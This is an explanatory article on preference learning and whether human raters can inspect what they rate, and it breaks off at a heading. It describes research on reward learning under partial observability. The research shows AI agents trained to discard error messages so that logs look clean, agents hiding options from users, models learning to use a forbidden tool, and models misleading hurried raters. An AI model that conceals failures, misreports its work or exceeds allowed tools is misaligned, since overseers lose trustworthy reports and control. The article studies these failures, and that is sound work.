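# Can Human Raters Inspect What They Rate? A Hidden Assumption of Preference Learning

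## What does preference learning assume about the people who rate outputs?

Preference learning trains AI models on people's judgments of which of two or more outputs is better. An output may be a chatbot's answer, a picture, video, speech, a program, or the record of a long task that a model carried out with software tools. Developers use the method when they cannot write a rule for a computer to score what they want. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the models trained with it. Researchers call the people who judge outputs annotators, labelers or evaluators.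 "Rater" covers them all, whether developers use their judgments to train a model or only to measure one.

Preference learning assumes that raters can accurately evaluate what a model does. *Our approach to alignment research* (Leike, Schulman and Wu, 2022), published by OpenAI, lists this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought people were still "pretty good at this", but expected trouble with harder jobs such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike still thought that people hired to rate a chatbot could usually tell whether its responses were good, but that eventually they would not be able to. The outputs being rated were short. OpenAI capped responses at 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis,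 2025), an audit of developers' published documents. A person can read that much carefully in a few minutes, but may find a minute of generated video or several thousand lines of code harder to inspect.

### How a choice becomes a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used simulated robots and Atari games to set the pattern that developers still follow. To train a chatbot this way, the developer has the model write two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices; Chalkidis reports that Meta gathered about 1.4 million for Llama 2. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, so that its numbers agree with the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers,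 the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting far from its starting point. Casper and colleagues note that without one, language models often learn to produce nonsense.

No one needs to look at the answers in that last step. In the 2017 experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest.

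The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for output A. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among raters. If A leads by 1 point, it predicts that 73% of choices will go to A, and if A leads by 3 points, 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

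Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the score r is implicit in the model's probabilities. DPO learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so raters' oversights still affect the model.

In the formula, the score r belongs to the whole output. In the 2017 version, it is a sum with a term for every moment of the clip. But a rater may choose based on only the opening paragraph of an essay or the first few seconds of a song, and the stored comparison doesn't show how much they inspected. A choice by someone who checked all 400 lines of a program carries the same weight as a choice by someone who read only the first screen.

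Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by building a 10% chance of a random answer into their reward model. This is a reasonable way to handle accidental slips, which favor neither output and average out over many comparisons. A flaw that raters cannot see does not average out, because each time they miss it, the flawed output gets a better rating than it deserves. Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters' mistakes reverse the ranking of two actions. Raters always recognize that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but they recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise think B is worthless, so B loses 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices scores B below A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

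So three quantities can differ. True quality is what an output is worth on full inspection, rated quality is what raters think it is worth, and the reward score is the reward model's prediction of the raters' judgment. Training raises the reward score. Much research concerns the gap between the reward score and rated quality, which better reward models can narrow. The gap between rated quality and true quality is already present in the ratings used to train the reward model.

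### Inspectability, and how it fails

Inspectability is how well a rater can perceive and understand the features that make an output good or bad, given the rater's time, tools and knowledge. It therefore depends on the rater as well as the output. A security engineer with a debugger and an afternoon can inspect a program that is opaque to a generalist who has two minutes and can only scroll through the code.

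Preference learning tacitly assumes that the people who actually rate outputs can inspect the features that matter to true quality well enough for those features to influence their choices roughly in proportion to how much they matter. Raters don't have to be perfect, but honesty alone is not enough. Theorists have usually made the stronger assumption that the rater observes everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points this out and works out what follows when that assumption is false.

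The standard illustration is an early failure described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Raters watched videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and chose the clips that looked more like grasping. Instead of gripping the object, the robot learned to put its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The raters weren't careless. They needed to judge how far the hand was from the camera, but from a single angle, a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. The researchers solved the problem without changing the raters, by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help them judge depth. This is an anecdote from a simulation, with no count of how often raters were fooled, but the cause is unusually clear.

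The robot hand example involves a feature that the rater is not shown, and rating more carefully cannot reveal such a feature. Software provides plainer examples. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs a program and diverts the error messages, so that the user sees a clean log. The same problem arises when a chatbot reads web pages before answering and the rater sees only the answer.

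Sometimes raters have the whole output on screen but no time to inspect it. Christiano and colleagues found that the time raters needed grew roughly in line with the length of the clip, except for very short clips. If outputs get longer and the time per judgment does not, coverage (the share of the output that the rater inspects) has to fall. Pay can make this worse. Casper and colleagues observe that companies often pay by the example, which rewards cutting corners.

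A rater may also look straight at a flaw and miss it because it is *too small or too brief* to perceive, such as a sixth finger on a hand in the back row of a crowd or a click of a few milliseconds in a recording. This failure is separate from a shortage of time because extra minutes do little to help, while magnification, slow playback or better headphones might help a lot.

A rater can also perceive a flaw without understanding it, as when someone who knows no law reads every word of a bad legal argument. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch story, in late 2024 Google stopped letting contract raters skip prompts outside their expertise. It told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note. The note is useful if somebody reads it, but the comparison that trains a reward model doesn't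 include it.

The closest published list is in Casper and colleagues, who distinguish mistakes from haste or inattention, partial observability, tasks too difficult for people to evaluate, and raters being misled by a model. They consider the first two tractable and the last two fundamental limits of the method. Their list has no separate entry for features too slight to perceive, which hardly arise in text but arise constantly in images, video and sound. Being misled is better understood as a result of failed inspection, since a confident tone has much less influence on raters who can check the facts. Casper and colleagues also warn that more time does not always solve the problem. In a study they cite, raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

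In the 2017 experiments, the researchers took more care over inspectability than the later fame of the robot hand suggests. Clips lasted one to two seconds and raters took three to five seconds to answer, so they had ample time to watch everything. Raters had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They were told to consider only events they had witnessed, and they could press a "can't tell" button to exclude a comparison from the data. In the robot tasks, the researchers removed a penalty for using large torques from the official goal because a person watching cannot see torque. That choice turned the assumption into a design rule that raters should be asked to teach only what they can see. Developers of general-purpose chatbots and video generators cannot simply remove what raters cannot see, because their users care about those parts too.

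### Missing a flaw and not minding it

Raters also disagree because they want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. Both have read and understood the answer, so their disagreement comes from taste and not from any of the four failures.

Overlooking a feature and not caring about it are easy to confuse because both show up in the data as a split vote. One way to tell them apart is to point the feature out and see whether the rater switches to the other output, which would suggest they had missed it. The test is imperfect because people also defer to whoever does the pointing. Agreement between raters doesn't settle the question, because raters who all overlook the same flaw agree perfectly.

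The importance of inspectability depends on what a developer wants from raters. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority because they represent the public. A rater can be wrong about whether a statement is true, but it is hard to say what being wrong would mean when the question is which answer people would rather have. Some projects collect such preferences. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries followed instructions to go by their own opinion and no outside standard. Inspectability still matters there, though less obviously, because a person who picks a picture without noticing the mangled hand in it has not expressed a preference for mangled hands.

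Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference and form one on the spot. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Better tools for inspecting outputs might not help raters without settled preferences, who may have seen everything and still had no view.

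### Collecting preferences in 2026

Developers collect many of these ratings through specialist vendors. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical smaller contract of around $500,000. Under such a contract, the vendor and developer agree on long written instructions, data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer may have to discard much of the early material. Raters usually see two responses side by side and mark a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce this to a simple choice between A and B before training. They also gather preferences from ordinary users, through thumbs-up buttons or by recording which of several generated pictures a customer picks. Models and automatic checks now also supply a large part of the training signal, and the balance between human and AI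 judgments in the latest models is not public.

Developers disclose little about how they collect preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Chalkidis searched the documents of six model families for answers to ten questions and found good answers only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama; after that, disclosure declined sharply or stopped. None of the ten questions covers how long raters had for a judgment. Casper and colleagues also leave this out of their recommended disclosures, which cover how companies choose and train raters and check their consistency. OpenAI put the human feedback behind InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours, but that total doesn't show how much time raters had for each comparison.

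The available figures on rating time come from marginal cases. Interface logs in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a research project with 21 raters, give a median of 47 to 48 seconds per judgment, after removal of idle pauses longer than 30 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 190 words, with none left for checking. A Guardian investigation, reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), quotes a rater of Google's Gemini whose time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes around two minutes, so the shorter limit mostly reduced the time for fact-checking. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports Google's reply that such ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact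 our algorithms or models". By that account, the 15-minute limit applied to evaluation, and the time Google allows for the comparisons that do train its models is still unknown.

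## What does a model learn when raters see only part of an output?

When time is short, some raters find a flaw and others miss it. What the reward model learns then depends on how many find it, as an invented example shows. Output B is more polished than output A, which is worth 0.5 points, but B also has a defect worth −2. On full inspection, B is therefore 1.5 points worse. Raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but only 10% of them notice the defect. Those who notice it pick B with probability sigmoid(−1.5), or 18%. The others see only the polish and pick B with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 62%. B's overall share of the choices is

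0.1 × sigmoid(−1.5) + 0.9 × sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 58%

To match that share, the reward model has to score B about 0.32 points above A. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards writing outputs that have the same defect as B.

| Raters who notice the defect | Choices that go to B | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | +0.50 |
| 10% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 28% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.40 |
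| 90% | 23% | −1.23 |
| 100% | 18% | −1.50 |

The reward model ranks the two outputs correctly only when more than about 28% of raters notice the defect. Even then, it understates the defect. If half of the raters notice it and B's polish is worth 1 point instead of 0.5, the model scores the two outputs equally, although B is 1 point worse.

Collecting more comparisons at the same notice rate only makes the wrong ranking more certain. At a 10% notice rate, A wins a majority of 100 comparisons by luck about one time in twenty, but almost never wins a majority of 1,000.

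A more serious defect hardly changes the result. Even if everyone who notices the defect rejects B, B still wins 0.9 × 62%, or 56%, of the comparisons. No defect, however severe, can reverse the ranking until about 20% of raters notice it, because a rater who finds a catastrophic flaw still casts only one vote. A rating scale that goes up to "much better" could record some of that severity, but only if developers kept the gradations for training.

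### Judging what probably happened

In this example, raters who miss the defect judge B as if it had none, but real raters often suspect that something is wrong without being able to see it. Lang and colleagues include such suspicions in their model of the rater.

They describe an agent's work as a sequence of states, s, which covers everything that happened, including the commands, changed files and errors. The return G(s) is the total reward a rater with a full view would assign to those states. The actual rater sees only the observations O(s), such as a log file, and uses them to form a belief about what happened, such as a 70% chance of one sequence of events and a 30% chance of another. The belief matrix **B** holds these probabilities, with a row for every possible log and a column for every possible sequence of events.

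The rater values a log at the probability-weighted average return of the events that could have produced it. To compare two logs, the rater applies the sigmoid formula to these averages. Researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the rater makes random mistakes, but fewer when the difference in value is large.

Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers the return as it appears to the rater, up to an added constant:

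G_obs(s) = the sum, over every possible sequence s′, of **B**(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

G corresponds to true quality and G_obs to rated quality. Lang and colleagues write J for the average true return of a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) and J_obs for its average apparent return. Users want a high J, but training selects for a high J_obs.

The rater's overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't.

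### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the policy that training selects with the truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the selected policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the rater overrates it more. The definition covers any policy that raises its rating partly by systematically producing false beliefs, even without any intention to deceive.

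*Overjustification* means that the selected policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J, so the rater judges it more accurately but it performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

Their central result, Theorem 4.5, applies when the same events always produce the same observations. If the selected policy looks best but is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

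The proof is short. For every sequence of events, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so the selected policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is called overjustification.

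Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as a bound in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. If the selected policy is truly worse by some amount, the rater's error must favor it by at least that amount.

Theorem 4.5 classifies failures but does not predict that they will occur. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which training selects the best policy even though raters overrate it, and others in which it selects a poor policy that raters underrate. Finding overrated outputs in an audit is therefore not enough to show that training went wrong, because the errors matter only if they change which policy looks best.

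The result also covers DPO, but it depends on the assumption about observations, which Lang and colleagues need to show that RLHF recovers G_obs. The invented example violates this assumption because chance determines whether a rater sees the defect. The discrepancy there is small, because B's average apparent lead is 0.1 × (−1.5) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.3, close to the fitted 0.32. But if the defect is worth −20, the average apparent lead falls to −1.5, while B's fitted lead is still 0.24. For severe flaws that few raters notice, maximizing G_obs would therefore be safer than what RLHF does.

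### The agent that discards its error messages

Lang and colleagues' main example is the assistant that diverts error messages. The assistant first installs drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card, which gains another 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The assistant can install CUDA with normal logging, which records both success and failure, or add a command that discards any error message. A success appears in the log either way. If the assistant conceals a failure, the user loses a further c points.

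A log that mentions only the drivers now has two explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and concealed the failure, for a total of −4 − c. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability of p_H, the log appears to be worth

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − c) = 1 − p_H × (5 + c)

A failure in plain view appears to be worth −4, which is what it is worth. Concealing a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

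p_H < 5 / (5 + c)

If concealment subtracts 1 point, raters have to be more than 83% sure that a bare log hides a failure before training favors honest logging. If it subtracts 20 points, the threshold is 20%. The values below assume a 50% chance of success, raters who are 50% sure that a bare log hides a failure, and a 1-point penalty for concealment.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
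|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy, which is a case of deceptive inflation. The user ends up half a point worse off than with honest logging, and the rater overrates the agent by 1.5 points.

Making raters more suspicious can backfire. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. Stopping leaves a bare log, which a rater with a 90% suspicion takes for a concealed failure and values at −4.4. The same rater correctly values a normally logged attempt at CUDA at −2.5. In this case of overjustification, RLHF selects the pointless attempt because it shows the rater that the agent concealed nothing.

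When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, RLHF doesn't find the best policy, however suspicious the rater is. Discarding errors always looks better than stopping, because it produces either the same bare log as stopping or a visible success.

The same difficulty arises in a second example, where an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal log records only failures. A verbose setting also records success, but the user dislikes the clutter. If raters tend to think a silent log means success, the agent can skip NumPy and still get credit for it. If they tend to think it means the agent did nothing, the verbose setting looks best. With a 50% chance of success and a clutter penalty of 1, RLHF switches from the verbose setting to skipping NumPy when the probability raters assign to success after a silent log passes 30%. Installing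 NumPy with the normal log is the best policy here, but it never looks best, because its successes look the same as doing nothing and its failures are visible.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on simulated choices while varying the costs and the rater's beliefs. The learned behavior switched where the theory predicted in every CUDA case and all but four NumPy cases. This confirms the mathematics, but it is not evidence about people, because the simulated raters were built to follow the formula.

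### What the choices leave open

Part of the problem is that the learning algorithm is built on the false assumption that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask how much the algorithm could infer if it were given exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log.

Even from an unlimited number of choices, a model can learn only how the rater values each log, and that value is an average over the events that might have produced it. Some changes to G leave all these averages unchanged, so no amount of feedback can detect them. These changes make up the kernel of the belief matrix, ker **B**. But a return must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, and a state must earn the same reward wherever it occurs. The operation Γ sums state rewards into returns, and im Γ is the set of returns it can produce.

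By Theorem 5.2, the rater's choices determine G up to an added constant and a member of ker **B** ∩ im Γ, the set of changes that meet both conditions. Lang and colleagues call this set the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, a learner that knows the rater's beliefs can recover what the rater wants.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent set errors to be discarded. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the rater's choices determine only the average of their rewards. A reward of 10 for each fits the data exactly, but so does 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with errors discarded. A learner that arrived at the second pair would train the agent to discard errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

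The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example. A silent log could mean a quiet success or no attempt, but other logs share states with the no-attempt case and so determine its value. The value of a quiet success then follows from the average.

Lang and colleagues used four small settings to compare standard RLHF with a learner given the rater's beliefs. They computed a simulated rater's choices for 28 pairs of event sequences, fitted a reward to each state, and found the policy that maximized those rewards.

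| Setting | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the rater's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Installs, discards errors | Installs, discards errors | Installs, logs normally |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs, logs normally | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
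| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs with verbose log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Knowing the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard RLHF did so in none. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the theory already predicted that standard RLHF would fail in these settings. The new method's one failure comes from the ambiguity in the CUDA example. The same ambiguity is present in the second setting, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck, so the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. They also construct a case in which a return that fits the rater's choices perfectly leads to a worse policy than ignoring the rater's limited view.

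### How much depends on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational and calculate expected returns from a log. They regard this assumption as optimistic and expect real raters, who don't behave this way, to cause problems at least as bad. They also show that no other way of choosing would always solve the problem. Suppose that an agent can aim for outcome a, b or c, that c is the right choice, and that raters cannot tell b from c. Aiming for c occasionally produces a by accident, but aiming for b never does. Whatever rule the raters follow, the learner has to give b and c the same score. If this score is higher than a's, the agent aims for b rather than c to avoid producing a. If it is lower, the agent aims for a.

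The failures disappear, and J_obs equals J, if the rater knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its consequences. Such a rater could estimate the policy's average return correctly without looking at any log. For example, a rater who knew that the CUDA agent always discards errors would read every bare log as a certain failure. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, but it shows that the failures arise because the rater's beliefs do not keep up with the agent's behavior. Training makes this harder because it keeps changing the agent, so a level of suspicion that was about right in the first week of data collection may be far too low by the last.

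The assumption that the learner knows the rater's beliefs is equally strong. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But the guarantee can be weak, because the bound includes a multiplier that can become very large when the rater's beliefs barely separate two possibilities.

More comparisons are unlikely to fix a wrong model of the rater. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyze a related problem in which the learner, not the rater, has the limited view and must infer the hidden state with an imperfect model. More comparisons shrink one part of their bound on the error in the learned reward, but not the part due to the imperfect model. Their setting is only an analogy for raters with a limited view, but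 the notice-rate example behaves the same way.

### Modeling beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with the belief matrix, which is that nobody forms probabilities over every possible sequence of events on a computer. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace these probabilities with beliefs about a few features that the rater cares about. In their model, each output has some amount of each feature, the rater may believe it has a different amount, and the rating is a weighted sum of the believed amounts. The learner is given the beliefs and has to infer the weights.

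This version also covers raters who see everything but do not understand it. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater judges four blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability, but the rater doesn't believe that any of the four does. The ratings then carry no information about how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, so a reward that favors vulnerable code can fit them perfectly.

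A fifth block, with a vulnerability that the rater notices, solves the problem. The rater believes that this block is valid but vulnerable and that the earlier one is valid and clean, so the difference between the two ratings is the weight on vulnerabilities. The learner can then penalize vulnerabilities everywhere, including in the block where the rater missed one.

Here, a rater only has to notice a given kind of defect once, somewhere, which is a much weaker requirement than in ordinary preference learning. In the notice-rate example, by contrast, about 28% of raters have to notice a defect before its effect on the ranking has the right sign. But the learner must know which defects the rater saw and which the rater missed, and developers who had a list of everything their raters missed could correct the ratings directly. Lang and Forré also assume exact numerical ratings with no noise.

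Lang and Forré answer that the learner may not need to know raters' exact beliefs. It can use a richer model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. If this richer model has no ambiguity, it leads to the right return. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. One set of representations would capture outputs as they are, and another as a rater sees them. The developer would fit weights to people's ratings using the second set, then apply those weights to the first.

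Getting an AI model to share a rater's blind spots is the hard part. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. A model might predict what a rater would say but still represent the vulnerability internally, and then the method would fail.

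The proposal becomes simpler when the rater's only limitation is missing information. The developer trains the reward model on exactly what the rater saw, and gives it the full record only later, when it scores the agent. Ordinary RLHF may instead train the reward model on the full record, paired with ratings from people who saw only part of it. The reward model can then learn to associate concealed errors with good ratings.

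The weighted sum is a further assumption. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) analyze how evaluators combine several criteria into an overall judgment, and find that common modeling assumptions can cause significant errors when they don't hold. Their method assumes only that doing better on a criterion never lowers the overall judgment. This is safer than assuming a weighted sum, but it doesn't help the learner identify what the evaluator failed to see.

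Li and colleagues object that belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for the open-ended language of real agent tasks. They also trained three small language models on a question-answering task where a forbidden tool gave access to the correct answers. When training rewarded only the final outcome, use of the tool rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in all three models. No human raters took part, so the experiment shows what happens when the evaluation ignores the agent's actions entirely, but it does not measure how much real raters miss. Lang and colleagues cite a separate experiment with human raters, in which language models learned to mislead raters who had little time.

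### When hiding information helps

A rater who sees a shortened log has less information, but may not be worse off. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that completely shares a person's goals would ever restrict what the person sees. They say an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world but leave the person better informed.

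In many cases a perfectly aligned assistant reveals its errors. Suppose that CUDA installs half the time, on a machine with logging switched off. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, gaining 1 point if CUDA is installed and losing 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets zero. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful install and gains half a point on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on.

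RLHF can train an agent to do the opposite because its reward is the rater's opinion of the log. In this game, the person acts on the log, and the person and the agent share the real consequences.

But Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for an aligned assistant to interfere. First, it may know something it can't communicate any other way. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will pick one from it, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If the assistant can explain the problem and the person can understand the explanation without effort, this reason disappears.

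The second reason is to learn what the person wants. An assistant could present two similar machines as if they were different types, watch which one the person picks, and use that choice in later decisions. This is less reassuring than the filtered list, because the person is choosing based on a difference in type that does not exist.

The third reason comes from the Boltzmann-rational model itself. Suppose a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 points, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the person always expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. With the manual, the person chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73%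 of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86 points.

Emmons and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a long manual being easier to misread, but their formula has no term for length. The summary does better only because Boltzmann-rational people are careless when little is at stake, and the summary keeps them from learning that little is at stake. A theory of raters who run out of time would need a term for the time reading takes, which neither Emmons and colleagues nor Lang and colleagues include.

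Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. Hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information, but it became more useful as the assistant's private information increased. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself.

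Whether the filtered list of CUDA versions counts as a loss of information depends on what the person knows about the filter. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy. They suggest that AI systems could disclose when they have filtered something and let users override the filter. Such a notice would help a rater only if it were accurate, and an agent in training gets its reward from the rater who reads it.

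## How can one tell whether raters inspected what they rated?

Whether training penalizes a defect depends on how many raters notice it, and a stored choice between A and B doesn't show that. To estimate it, researchers can log which parts of an output the rater opened, plant known defects and count how many the rater finds, compare verdicts with a trusted answer, or give the rater more time, tools or knowledge and see whether the verdict changes. According to *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), language researchers commonly report how far raters agree with each other, which doesn't measure how many of them noticed a defect.

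### Coverage logs

For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare pairs of chatbot responses, which averaged about 135 words each. The interface blurred the text, and raters revealed words by moving the mouse over them, so the software could record what they read and in what order. A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that count, raters read 55% of the words in the responses. They skipped more of the response they rejected, and the skipped words clustered near the end.

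The 55% exaggerates the neglect, because even careful readers pass quickly over words like "the" and would score well below 100%. Stopping early can also be sensible, for example when the first line shows that a response is off topic. Where raters skip is more informative than how much they skip. If they tend to stop before the end, they are more likely to miss a false statement in the last paragraph than the same statement in the first.

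Coverage can show that a rater never saw something, but not that the rater understood what they saw. Logs of how much of an audio clip a rater played have the same limitation. De Langis and colleagues also found that coverage was practically the same among raters who agreed with each other (58%) and raters who disagreed (57%), and concluded that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of ratings. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because two raters who both skip the last paragraph can easily miss the same mistake and still agree.

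### Planted defects

Researchers can plant a defect in a text and see whether raters notice it. Zhang and Su (2026) did this in *DramaGrow* with AI-written scripts for five-episode Chinese dramas, which are too long to take in at a glance. Five raters each judged 96 pairs: 24 of scenes, 48 of episodes and 24 of full series. In 30 of the pairs, the two texts were identical except that Zhang and Su had damaged one, for instance by cutting the hook at the end of an episode or deleting the setup for a later payoff. They didn't tell raters which pairs they had altered.

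All five raters exceeded the 75% attention threshold that Zhang and Su had set in advance for these pairs. Of the 30 changes, 27 passed a validity check, which means that a majority of the panel confirmed the intended loss of quality. Zhang and Su wanted a dependable reference for testing AI judges, so they treated a change that the panel didn't confirm as a bad test item. If the panel had overlooked a change that did real damage, Zhang and Su would have dropped it too, without recording a miss, so 27 out of 30 shouldn't be read as a 90% detection rate.

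The damage in these 30 pairs was also limited to craft. Zhang and Su put contradictions between episodes, and characters who act on secrets nobody has told them, in a separate set, which they checked against the story's specification and used to test AI judges. Those errors would have been a harder test of whether a person can keep five episodes in mind. The raters took 237 to 866 minutes to judge the same 96 pairs, or about 2.5 to 9 minutes a pair. Even the fastest rater passed the threshold, so many of the changes were probably fairly easy to see.

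*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a reviewer missed a flaw or the test item was bad. Reviewers compare two plans for a machine-learning experiment, one taken from a published paper and the other with a subtle flaw added, and choose the sounder one. After choosing, they see the flaw and judge whether it is fair and consequential. A reviewer who picks the flawed plan and then agrees that the flaw matters has missed it, although some may agree only out of deference.

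Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers drawn from databases. Checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of the planted errors, and fixed rules stopped every error of the kind they were written for. But the whole system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model itself produced. No people took part, so the size of the gap may differ for human raters. The likely cause still applies to studies of human raters, because researchers can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

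A researcher can also change the procedure instead of the outputs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. On four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Raters objected in only 9% of these 200 trials. One praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

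This suggests that many raters remember little of what they read, but 91% probably overestimates inattention. Raters could no longer see the two responses side by side, and some may have noticed a swap without saying so, since 40% of raters showed some awareness of the swaps. A rater could also have read both responses carefully a minute earlier and then forgotten which one they chose.

### What attention checks test

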